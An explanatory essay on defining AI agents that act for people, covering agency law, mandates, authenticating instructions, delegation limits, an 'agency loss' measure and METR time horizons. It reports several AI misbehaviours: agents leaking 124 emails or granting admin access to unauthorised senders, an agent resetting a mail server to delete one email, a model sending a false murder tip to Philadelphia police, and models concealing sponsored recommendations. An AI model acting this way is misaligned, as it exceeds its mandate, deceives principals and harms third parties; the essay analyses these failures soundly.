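# Operational definitions of agency in AI agents that act for people

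## Agents, principals and operational definitions

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as booking a flight or repairing a piece of software, without a person directing every step. Many agents are assistants that act for a particular person or organisation, their principal, often using the principal's accounts, money and name. Researchers and companies have never agreed on which systems to call agents. Without a fixed definition, a buyer cannot compare two products and a legislator cannot tell which systems a rule would cover. An operational definition settles the question by stating the observations or tests that decide whether a system is an agent, and to what degree.

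### Two senses of the word

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, found that the definitions computer scientists were using in the 1990s drew on two senses of "agent", one who acts and "one who acts in place of another with permission". A cleaning agent that dissolves grease fits the first sense, while an estate agent who sells a house for its owner fits both. Franklin and Graesser chose to define the first sense because anybody who acts in place of another must also act. That inference is sound, but their definition leaves the question of permission for later, and permission distinguishes an estate agent from a stranger who sells somebody else's house.

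Capability and permission vary separately. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes a nonprofit advocacy group's terms for the two. "Agenticity" is the degree to which a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. "Agentiality" is the degree to which it has real authorisation to represent its user, which the group called a measure of relationship. An email filter has its owner's permission but hardly any capability, while a very capable system that breaks into the owner's mailbox has no permission. An assistant needs both, and it gets permission from its mandate, the revocable authorisation that defines what it may do for its principal.

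### What an AI agent consists of

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in response. On its own, it can describe how to change a train ticket but cannot change one. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are functions that other software can run, such as searching fares, reading a calendar or sending an email. A tool call is a piece of the model's output that triggers one of these functions.

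The harness is the software that makes the connection. It is built around a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for the company's own programming agent. Suppose someone asks for a morning train to Lyon on Thursday. The harness combines the request with its general instructions and a description of each tool, and sends the text to the model. The model returns a tool call for a timetable search. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, or until something else ends the run, such as an error or a maximum number of turns. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists both among the usual exit conditions.

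Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and its harness (the software that runs it as an agent) together. The same model can rebook flights in one harness and only chat in another, so a definition should attribute any agency to the combination.

The harness also supplies memory. A model does not carry information from one conversation into the next, and Anthropic's workshop announcement *Agents that remember* warns developers that an agent loses everything it learned each time they close a session. Developers usually address this by storing notes outside the model and putting the relevant ones back into its input later.

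The trajectory is the full sequence of an assistant's observations, model calls and actions during a run. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards. In Anthropic's example, the trajectory may end with a message that a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

### Operational definitions and how they fail

Many clinics define fever operationally, as a body temperature of 38 °C or more. The definition uses a thermometer and a fixed threshold, and two nurses who apply it will nearly always agree. It also measures degree, since 40 °C is a higher fever than 38.2 °C. But when the thermometer is placed under the tongue, the test can count a healthy person as feverish if they have just drunk hot tea, or miss a fever in someone who has been sucking ice.

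Tests of AI agents go wrong in the same two ways. A grader that reads only the closing message will pass an agent that claims to have made a booking it never made. Tests can also fail an agent that did the task, as Anthropic describes in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. If a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, and the automatic check looked in one particular location, an agent could write a good script and still fail. In another test, which simulated an airline desk, Claude Opus 4.5 solved a booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. This failed the test as written, although Anthropic judged the solution better for the customer. An airline that had put the agent on its desk might well agree with the result, so whether the test was wrong depends on whether the agent was acting for the airline or the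 customer.

Definitions of agency themselves raise a harder problem, because they can admit devices as simple as a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it senses later. They wanted to separate agents from ordinary programs, and their definition does exclude a payroll program, for two reasons. The program's output does not normally change its later input, and it runs once and then stops until something calls it again. But a thermostat qualifies, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next.

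Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as an agent, but conceded that such a large class was of little use until someone added further requirements. Other readers take the thermostat as proof that the definition is wrong. Better measurement can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what agency is. Doctors can use other signs of illness to tell when a thermometer is misleading because they broadly agree on what a fever is. The two sides can still ask whether a definition sorts systems usefully for a given purpose, and one that includes thermostats is not much help to somebody choosing software to run a diary.

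Under the 1996 definition, agency is relative to an environment, and this idea carries over well to assistants. A robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a dark room. Likewise, an assistant that has lost access to its principal's calendar is no longer an agent with respect to that calendar, however capable its model is.

### Two companies, two definitions

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents but define them differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". IBM used almost the same phrase in the 1990s, when it described software that acts "on behalf of a user or another program". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* leaves the user out of its definition. It reserves the word "agent" for systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", and contrasts these with workflows, in which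 a programmer has set the path in code beforehand.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions classify some systems differently. A model that explores a video game in a loop, choosing every move, directs its own process, so it meets Anthropic's definition. But if it plays for nobody in particular, it has no user to be the "you" in OpenAI's definition. A calendar service might ask a model whether each invitation is work or private, then use fixed code to accept one kind and decline the other. The service gets a job done for its user, which seems to be enough for OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic would class it as a workflow.

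The second disagreement mostly disappears on a fuller reading. OpenAI excludes applications in which the language model does not control the workflow, such as simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers, so it would probably exclude the calendar service too. Anthropic describes agents as starting from a human user's command or a discussion with one. In practice the two companies are building much the same kind of system, but they still differ on whether acting for someone is part of the definition of an agent or just how people use agents.

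Neither sentence is an operational definition as it stands. Anthropic's comes closer, since an engineer can read the code and see whether the next step comes from a programmer's rule or from the model's output. But that check can't measure degrees of agency or show whether the principal wanted the step taken. OpenAI's "independently" could mean working without a human for an hour or for a month. Its "accomplish" implies success, so on a literal reading, an assistant that tries and fails to rebook a cancelled flight was not an agent for that task, even though a human travel agent who fails is still a travel agent.

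Each company's definition also varies between documents. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* omits the user and defines an agent as a system that can "plan, decide, and act independently to achieve a goal" within guardrails that humans set. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, also for business readers, instead suggests thinking of an agent as a "smart digital assistant", which implies a user.

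### The complaint that the term has lost its meaning

In *Intelligent Agents*, an early survey of the field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) offered a "weak notion" of agency (autonomy, communication with other agents, timely response to change, and initiative) and warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term if its meaning went undiscussed. Thirty years later, Bent argued that the term had indeed been diluted. Her evidence includes two papers from the same AI conference, both with agents in the title. In one, the agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they are programs that learn by trial and error to play hide and seek and find treasure. She says benchmarks have diverged too, because each set of designers tests whatever it assumes an agent to be. She proposes combining minimum requirements with graded dimensions, and calls the result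 "agenticness" rather than "agency" to avoid the philosophical question of whether a system acts intentionally.

Lazzaro (2025), in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype*, reported that some vendors used "agent" for fully autonomous systems and others for fixed workflows, and that many products once sold as "AI assistants" had simply been renamed. The research firm CB Insights had surveyed more than 40 customers, many of whom described a gap between the marketing and what they got. Nearly half named reliability as a problem, so the vague use of "agent" was not the only cause of the gap, but it left customers without a way to compare products or test results.

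By September 2025, people who build language-model agents arguably shared a definition of "agent", but the agreement was narrower than it looked. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025), by the software developer Simon Willison, who collects such definitions, proposed that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison thought the argument was nearly over. An Anthropic speaker had given almost the same definition that May, and the loop in OpenAI's programming agent fits it. A month later, in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, Willison noted that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy meant something far more demanding, a system one could treat "almost like an employee or an intern", which would among other things remember what people told it. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no standard definition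 a year after Willison's September post. They also cite a study in which some users hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they could not tell how far it would go in response.

Willison's definition describes the machinery well, but it covers both a loop that runs one search and stops and a loop that manages someone's diary for a year. The people in that study were worried about the difference between the two.

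### "Take care of my travel and calendar"

Wooldridge and Jennings opened their survey with an imagined scene. A researcher is editing a file when a digital assistant interrupts to say that a conference has accepted the researcher's paper. Without prompting, the assistant looks into travel arrangements and soon presents a summary of the cheapest and most convenient options.

Software can now do all of that, and a principal can hand over the whole area by saying "take care of my travel and calendar". An assistant given this instruction might be able to read and send the principal's email, edit the calendar, search fares and pay with a stored card. The instruction doesn't list tasks or set an end point, so it still applies after the first trip is over. Some products keep an assistant running, or restart it at intervals, so it can act on such instructions while the principal is asleep.

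Then the acceptance arrives for a conference in Lisbon in three months. The conference overlaps with a weekly meeting that the principal chairs, and today's cheapest fare is non-refundable. Nobody has asked the assistant to book a flight. It could buy the ticket, hold a refundable one, write to ask, move the meeting, or do nothing until the principal mentions Lisbon. Each of these could arguably count as taking care of travel and calendar. An engineer who inspected the code would find the harness running the same loop in every case, with the same model directing the same tools.

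Bent rated a very similar assistant, one that keeps a calendar, plans travel and makes calls for its user. She placed it at the middle of three levels of autonomy because it handles routine tasks alone but needs confirmation for significant decisions. She offered the rating as an illustration and based it on a description of the system rather than a test. A test would need a rule for which decisions are significant, and the Lisbon fare might be trivial to one principal and a month's travel budget to another.

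## What it means to act on someone's behalf

Acting on someone's behalf is a relation between two parties. Whether the assistant may buy the Lisbon ticket depends on what its principal has authorised, which nobody can learn from the assistant's code. Lawyers have judged such relations for centuries, mostly those involving human brokers, clerks and managers, and economists have studied their costs since the 1970s.

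Acting on someone's behalf is easy to confuse with being useful to them, being owned by them, or being set in motion by them. A price-comparison site can save a traveller money while working for the airlines that pay it commission. A taxi belongs to the taxi company but goes where the passenger asks. A burglar who breaks a window sets off the alarm, but the alarm doesn't act for the burglar. With an AI assistant, these relations often involve different parties. The vendor owns the system, the customer gives it instructions, and any stranger who sends an email may set it in motion.

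### The elements of agency in common law

American agency law comes mostly from court decisions. Courts and legislatures widely treat the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of those decisions, as authoritative. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes its definition, under which agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees to have another, the agent, act for them and under their control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests before its own. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes a further element from the Restatement's introduction, the agent's power to affect the principal's legal relations, for instance by committing the principal to a contract with an airline.

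When the agent is an AI system, the principal's assent is the easiest element to identify. Someone who types "take care of my travel and calendar" and connects a bank card has plainly assented. It is harder to say who the principal is. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out that agency law assumes a pair, a principal and an agent, whereas an AI agent's actions are shaped by the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer of the harness and the user. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of their paper, describes a traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent for a flight from San Francisco to Seattle under $300. Even if the traveller is happy with the result, they are at best the third party, a customer dealing with somebody else's agent.

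An AI assistant does not meet the legal test because it cannot consent to act as an agent. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Agents Aren't Agents* explains that a program cannot make an agreement, hold property or forfeit a licence, and that programming it to behave dutifully does not place it under a legal duty. The company that provides the assistant could consent instead, but the company would then be the legal agent. It would probably also set terms that favour itself, since providers often use their terms of service to cap liability and rule out class actions.

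The principal has some control, since a user can redirect the assistant, withdraw its access or cancel the subscription. Cheong and colleagues object that control is really spread over the model's weights (the numbers set in training), hidden instructions, tools and safety filters, none of which the user can see or change. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a client cannot see a lawyer's thoughts either and still has the right to instruct and dismiss the lawyer. Lawyers also refuse unlawful instructions, so a filter that blocks some requests does not by itself end the principal's control. The paper's argument about outsiders is stronger. A hotel can bribe a human travel agent or send a forged letter, but it can't insert orders into the agent's thinking through the wording of its website. Attackers can do roughly that to a language model.

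Assistants can already affect their principals' legal relations in practice. One that has a card and an airline login can buy a ticket that its principal has to pay for. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which was liable when its customer-service chatbot promised a price that the airline did not want to offer. That result doesn't depend on calling the chatbot an agent, because if a program is an instrument, its promise is the airline's own.

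Legal scholars disagree about whether the Restatement's comment should stand. Kolt notes that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the comment cites only one supporting article and omits earlier opposing work. Some scholars argue that if a principal uses a computer as they would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Others think the result would be unrecognisable as agency. One possible compromise is to treat the case for applying agency law as stronger the more autonomous a system is.

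The legal scholar Simon Chesterman identifies a problem with the continuum. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. If the law treated a highly autonomous program as an agent, the principal might escape liability when the program's errors were most serious, and the program has no money to pay damages. For liability, at least, treating the program as an instrument seems safer for everyone except the principal.

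### Agency law as a guide for engineers

Neither Kolt nor Desai and Riedl ask courts to treat assistants as legal agents, so they avoid most of this dispute. Kolt uses agency law as a source of well-tested questions. For example, if a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, the questions include which methods the user has implicitly ruled out, when the AI agent must report back or seek consent, and whether it may hand part of the work to others. Agency law has long dealt with such questions about human managers, and an assistant's developer has to answer them too, if only by default.

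Desai and Riedl treat the law as a specification of harms to avoid, then look for engineering that avoids them. To limit an agent's authority, they rely mainly on the application programming interface (API), the fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. If an airline's API lets an assistant reserve a seat but not pay for it, the assistant can't overspend there, whereas the law can usually only punish a human agent afterwards. They consider this kind of control arguably stronger than legal discipline. They also find that value alignment, the practice of training models to respect human values in general, omits an agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want to add them.

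Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents fail the duties that agency law imposes, which they group as loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Some of their evidence is strong. In one study they cite, an AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another study, of 14 leading AI agents, found that 18 months of gains in accuracy had not made them correspondingly reliable from one run to the next. A human agent who behaved like this would fear for their income and reputation, but an AI agent has neither. Someone must therefore build in that caution by turning the duties once used to judge an agent's conduct into design specifications written in advance.

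Cheong and colleagues give that change as a reason for doubt, while Desai and Riedl recommend nearly the same change. Their disagreement depends on whether anyone can write a complete enough specification and get a model to follow it. Findings about current failures are relevant but can't settle this, because later systems may be more reliable.

The argument about loyalty depends less on capability. Cheong and colleagues hold that an assistant cannot give its user undivided loyalty while it also follows its provider's rules, and that an assistant that ignored the provider's safety rules would be dangerous. They seem to conflate safety rules with rules that serve the provider's commercial interests. A hidden preference for the provider's commercial partners would make an assistant disloyal, but safety rules need not, since the law has never asked a human agent to commit crimes for a client.

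### Hidden information and diverging interests

Economists use "agency" more loosely than lawyers do. Their principal-agent theory covers any arrangement in which one party relies on another's choices, including relationships that the Restatement does not count as true agency, such as that between shareholders and directors. Problems arise when the agent knows things that the principal doesn't and also has different interests. For example, a travel agent who earns commission and knows fares that the client can't see can sell a more expensive flight as the best available. The agent would just pick the best flight if they had no stake in the choice, and would struggle to hide a bad one if the client could see the same fares.

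An assistant that compares hundreds of fares and shows its principal only one meets the first condition, because it has information the principal lacks. It less obviously meets the second, that its interests diverge from the principal's, because a program has no financial interests of its own. One answer is that its vendor does. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Interests can also diverge in effect without anyone gaining, when the assistant pursues a poor version of what the principal asked for.

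The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt doubts that any of them will carry over well to AI agents. Paying for good results may not change how a program pursues a goal, people can't watch decisions made at machine speed, and fines have no obvious target. Monitoring seems more workable than the other two. A harness can log every tool call, which no human travel agent does, although a person or another program still has to read the log.

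### The mandate

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) turns this mixture of law and economics into formal definitions. It is a theoretical paper by one author at a company, Wyrde AI, and reports no experiments. Readers can judge the definitions by how well they classify cases, but there is no evidence yet that assistants built to follow them serve people better.

The central concept is the mandate, which Ferreira defines as a record of what the agent may do on the principal's behalf, including its goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. At a minimum, the principal must create the mandate through their own act of authorisation, the agent's behaviour for that principal must originate from it, and the principal must be able to revoke it. A mandate may cover a single task, or it may be a standing mandate that stays in force across many.

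The definition keeps the principal's assent and control from the common-law test, though control may mean only the power to revoke. It drops the agent's consent and any power over legal relations. Without the consent requirement, the definition can apply to software, but the mandate then records only what the assistant may do, and no one has promised the principal that the assistant will do it well.

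Ferreira also separates the mandate from ownership. An owner keeps the system running and can shut it down, while a principal can end its authority to act for them. The owner may be a vendor and the principal a customer. If the customer revokes the mandate, the software may keep running, but it is no longer authorized to book the customer's flights.

Ferreira therefore uses the word "autonomous" in an unusual way. An agent is autonomous only when nobody holds a mandate over it, wherever its goals came from. Otherwise it is a delegated agent. A self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however little help it needs on the road. The definition also works well for a hired driverless taxi, where the passenger who chose the destination holds the mandate for the trip, though the company owns the car. People ordinarily call both cars autonomous because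 they drive themselves, regardless of whom they are driving for.

To act on a mandate, an assistant has to translate it into intentions, permissions (which Ferreira calls "policy") and priorities ("profile"). The paper's example is "take care of my travel". The intentions might be to monitor and book trips, the permissions might cap spending and forbid unconfirmed bookings, and the priorities might favour punctuality. But the principal said nothing about a cap or punctuality, so the assistant or its developer must have got them from somewhere else, such as past trips or a default setting.

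An agent can fail its principal without being selfish. An assistant that gives punctuality too much weight might book an extra hotel night before every morning meeting, wasting the principal's money while faithfully following its interpretation of the mandate. The principal sees only the traces of that interpretation in bookings, messages and logs, and Ferreira notes that a log can record a tool call without recording why it seemed appropriate. Developers could ask principals to approve the interpretation in writing. That should work for a spending cap but less well for priorities, which people often discover only when somebody gets them wrong.

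### What counts as an instruction

An assistant that manages a mailbox reads a great many sentences in the imperative. The conference organisers write "register by Friday", a colleague writes "send me the slides", and a fraudster writes "pay this invoice today". Ferreira sets three conditions for a message to count as an instruction to the assistant, all of which it must meet:

- **An authorised source.** The message comes from the principal or from someone else with authority over the assistant, and the system has authenticated the sender instead of guessing from the content.
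- **Directive content.** The message tells the assistant to act. "Handle this" is enough, even though it leaves the choice of action open.
- **A call to act now.** A rule that the principal adopted earlier authorises later behaviour but does not command it.

A message that fails any of these conditions is information for the assistant, not an instruction. The organisers' email gives the assistant a good reason to think about registration, but it is addressed to the principal, and the organisers have no authority over the assistant. If the assistant then books a flight under its general mandate, it is taking proactive action, because no current instruction called for the booking.

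A phishing email that demands an urgent transfer fails the first condition. Ferreira says the assistant should treat it as evidence of a likely scam, never as a command. That is clearly right, but a language model might not treat it that way. Cheong and colleagues explain that a model processes all the text in its input in the same way and cannot reliably verify who wrote what. In one case they cite, AI agents disclosed 124 emails, containing bank account numbers and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. In another, someone obtained administrator access by using a false display name in a new chat channel.

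The harness has to authenticate orders, for example by accepting them only through a channel that requires the principal's login. Even a login is only a proxy for authorisation, since a thief with the principal's password would pass the check. And if the assistant is to read email, the harness has to pass the text to the model even when it labels the email as untrusted.

Ferreira adds that an instruction cannot widen the mandate. If the mandate forbids non-refundable fares and the principal types "just book the cheap one", the assistant still may not book a cheap non-refundable fare unless the principal issues the message as an amendment, through the same act of authorisation that created the mandate. A human secretary would probably treat the message as permission, and many principals would find the assistant's refusal maddening. But the rule limits the harm that a stolen phone or a careless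 remark can cause. Whether that protection is worth the annoyance surely depends on the boundary, since a principal might want strict enforcement for bank transfers and very little for seat choices.

### Passing authority on

An assistant may hand part of a job to another agent, which may hand part of that to a third. Ferreira requires that authority never grow along the way. If agent *i* delegates to agent *j*, everything *j* may do must lie within what *i* granted it:

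permitted(*j*) ⊆ granted(*i* → *j*)

Say the principal allows €250 for the Lisbon hotel, and the assistant asks a booking agent to find a room for up to €120. The booking agent cannot accept a €150 room, although the principal's limit would cover it. It has to ask the assistant, which can raise the €120 limit.

Where several parties set hard limits, the assistant may do only what all of them allow. If a principal permits business class but an employer permits only economy, the assistant may book only economy. Ferreira treats preferences differently. If one manager likes early flights and another likes late ones, the assistant needs an explicit rule for resolving the conflict and must not quietly settle on noon.

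Containment is a design requirement, and natural-language instructions are a poor way to enforce it. An assistant that summarises its instructions for a booking agent may omit the word "refundable". API controls of the sort Desai and Riedl favour are more reliable, because a payment service with a €120 limit will decline a larger charge however the summary is worded. But a spending limit cannot ensure that the booking serves the purpose of the trip, since the booking agent could stay well within its authority and still choose a room an hour from the conference.

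### Agency loss

So far the definitions say whether an act was authorised. They don't say how good it was, and an assistant that does nothing for a year will rarely exceed its authority. Ferreira measures the shortfall as agency loss:

L = V(best authorised behaviour) − V(behaviour chosen)

V is the value of a behaviour under the mandate, judged by what an evaluator can establish about the situation rather than by the assistant's own estimate. When both behaviours are authorised, L is never negative, and it is zero only if the assistant chose something at least as good as any authorised alternative.

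In the Lisbon case, suppose the mandate allows refundable bookings up to €250 and requires confirmation before the assistant buys a non-refundable ticket or moves a meeting the principal chairs. Today a refundable fare costs €210 and a non-refundable one costs €130. An evaluator who knows that the principal wants to attend might give the options the following ratings out of 100, which are invented to show the arithmetic.

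| Behaviour | Authorised? | Value | Agency loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the refundable fare and point out the clash | Yes | 90 | 0 |
| Write to ask before booking anything | Yes | 75 | 15 |
| Do nothing until the principal mentions Lisbon | Yes | 40 | 50 |
| Buy the non-refundable ticket without asking | No | 95 | Scored separately |
| Move the weekly meeting without asking | No | 20 | Scored separately |

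Asking costs 15 points because the fare may rise while the principal is thinking. Waiting for the principal to bring up Lisbon costs 50.

The non-refundable ticket shows why unauthorised acts need a separate score. The principal does go to Lisbon, the ticket saves €80, and the evaluator rates the purchase above every authorised option. The formula would give 90 − 95 = −5, a better-than-perfect score for an assistant that ignored its limits. In an average, a few such lucky purchases could cancel out real losses. Ferreira keeps violations out of the formula and grades each one by severity from 0 to 1, with a harsher rule for boundaries that the parties have marked as inviolable.

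Because the evaluator may know more than the assistant, a sensible choice can still produce a loss. Suppose the principal has phoned the organisers to say they aren't coming, and the mailbox and calendar contain no record of the call. Doing nothing might then be worth 90 and holding the fare 50, so an assistant that holds the fare loses 40 points through no obvious fault of its own. Ferreira intends this, and lists missing information as one of five sources of loss, along with a mistranslated mandate, problems with authority, poor coordination between agents, and learning that drifts in the wrong direction. L therefore measures how well the whole arrangement served the principal and shouldn't be read as a measure of blame.

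The formula is also broader than Ferreira's description of it. The paper distinguishes agency loss from lack of capability, and says agency loss arises when the conditions of delegation contribute to the failure. But if an assistant misreads a timetable and books a worse flight, the formula gives a positive loss, just as it would if the assistant had misunderstood its mandate. An evaluator would have to investigate separately to tell incompetence from a failure of delegation.

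A bigger practical problem is obtaining V. Ferreira expects benchmark designers to supply reference values for tests, and in ordinary use the evaluator would rely on records and the principal's corrections. Until there is a standard method for producing the ratings, two evaluators can apply the formula correctly and still disagree about the result. They might agree more easily on which authorised option was best, which is enough to tell whether the loss was zero.

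### A setpoint and a police form

A thermostat is an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition. Ferreira says it isn't, because it doesn't weigh what matters in a situation or choose among responses. Its setpoint still passes the test for a minimal, partial mandate, because somebody chooses 20 °C, the device maintains that temperature on their behalf, and they can change or clear the setting at any time. Ferreira calls such a device a delegated system rather than a delegated agent. The common law would recognize much less of an agency relationship here, since a thermostat neither consents to anything nor makes contracts.

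The distinction between acting for someone and being an agent is useful for describing devices, but whether a device has a mandate is hard to observe. Ferreira excludes settings that merely tune a service the system already provides, but allows that the same setting can count as a mandate if a principal records it as an act of delegation. Of two identical thermostats set to 20 °C, one could have a mandate and the other not. An inspector would have to know what each owner meant by turning the dial, which is awkward for an operational definition.

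The false police tip, a real case, is a harder test. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) names none of the organisations involved, but lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action. It describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

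It would be odd to say that the model sent the police a false lead on Anthropic's behalf, even though Anthropic built the model and caused it to act, and the exercise as a whole was for Anthropic's benefit. Ferreira's conditions for an instruction don't explain why, because the task seems to meet all of them: it came from the people running the exercise, told the model to act, and called for immediate action. The explanation must lie in the scope of the mandate.

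In a separate case, according to Anderson, an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. If the task told it to stop there, it exceeded its authority. The published description of the Philadelphia task includes no such stopping point, and a literal reading of the instruction to invent tasks and carry them out might cover sending the form. On that reading, the tip was authorised but very bad, and counts as agency loss because almost any other example task would have served Anthropic better.

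The common law deals with the gap better because, as Cheong and colleagues explain, it requires an agent to interpret the scope of its authority reasonably under the circumstances. No sensible employee told to practise on random web pages would think the employer had agreed to a false murder tip, so the model exceeded its authority whether or not anyone had written the limit down. Ferreira's definitions can also support this conclusion, because they include outside authorities among the parties whose hard limits bind an agent. A law against false reports to the police would prohibit the tip whatever the mandate contained.

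Agency loss captures little of the harm to the police or the victim's family. They are not the principal, and V values outcomes according to the mandate, so harm to them lowers V only if the mandate gives weight to it. Kolt argues for this reason that AI agents should be loyal to a wider set of interests than their users'. The police also had less information than anyone. CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) that they learned of the tip's origin from Anthropic on 7 October. The model had sent the tip more than eleven weeks earlier.

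## What it means to act continuously

An assistant can hold a standing mandate for years while running for only a few minutes a day. Companies call such assistants "long-running" or "always-on", which could mean that the task, the running program, the memory or the authority to act lasts. An observer would check each of these differently.

| What lasts | How an observer could check |
| --- | --- |
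| The task | Time a skilled person doing the same work |
| The running program | Compare when the process started and when it stopped |
| The memory | Tell the assistant something and see whether it uses it in a new session a month later |
| The mandate | Find the authorisation and see whether the principal has revoked it |

An agent's task length, running time, memory and mandate can each be long while the others are short. An agent may need three hours to write a program that would take an engineer two days. A script that watches a web page for a price change may run for weeks on a simple job. A chatbot may remember its user's nut allergy for years and have no authority to act between conversations. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani separates task length, long-running execution and "persistent agency", in which an identity with its own memory outlives any single task, but adds that they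 blur together in practice. Even persistent agency differs from a mandate, because the principal can revoke the mandate while the assistant's memories remain.

### Task length and the time horizon

The best-known measure in this area is the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes for leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%.

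To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to human time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

The constants *a* and *b* describe the agent. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *a* = *b* log *t*. For 80% reliability, *a* must exceed *b* log *t* by log 4, so the 80% horizon is always shorter.

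METR says that the time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a long horizon can finish its work in a short time. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

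The figures rose quickly in 2026 and soon passed the range the test could measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities still follow an exponential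 trend but that models remain weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get barely harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

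Real work is messier than METR's tasks, as METR says. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

For an assistant, METR's rule that a long task can't be split into independent pieces matters more than its numbers. A thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Running somebody's diary for a year seems to be a few thousand five-minute tasks, which a model with a half-hour horizon should be able to manage.

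### How an always-on assistant works

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that are called always-on even though they spend most of their time asleep. An event wakes the agent, which does a stretch of work called a run, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. During the run it uses the same loop of model and tools as any other agent, and the transcript of messages and tool calls is called its session. The machinery around the loop makes the agent always-on, and Anthropic divides this machinery into an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

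Suppose the Lisbon acceptance arrives at two in the morning. The mail service writes an event to the inbox, which at its simplest is a database table. A separate program, the worker, takes events from the table and starts the runs. If the mail service started the assistant directly, a calendar alert arriving at the same moment might start a second, competing run, and a crash could lose the email. The table also records the status of each event, and the system can discard duplicates. Otherwise, if the mail service sent the same notice twice, the assistant might book two seats to Lisbon.

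The assistant holds a refundable fare until Friday and needs a timer to wake it before the hold expires. The timer has to outlast the run that set it. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers who use the company's servers, describes a platform that puts an idle agent to sleep after about two minutes. A countdown inside the running program disappears when the agent sleeps, but a schedule written to the database survives and wakes the agent on time. If the principal revokes the mandate on Wednesday, Friday's timer still fires, so the harness has to check the assistant's authority when the assistant wakes as well as when it sets the timer.

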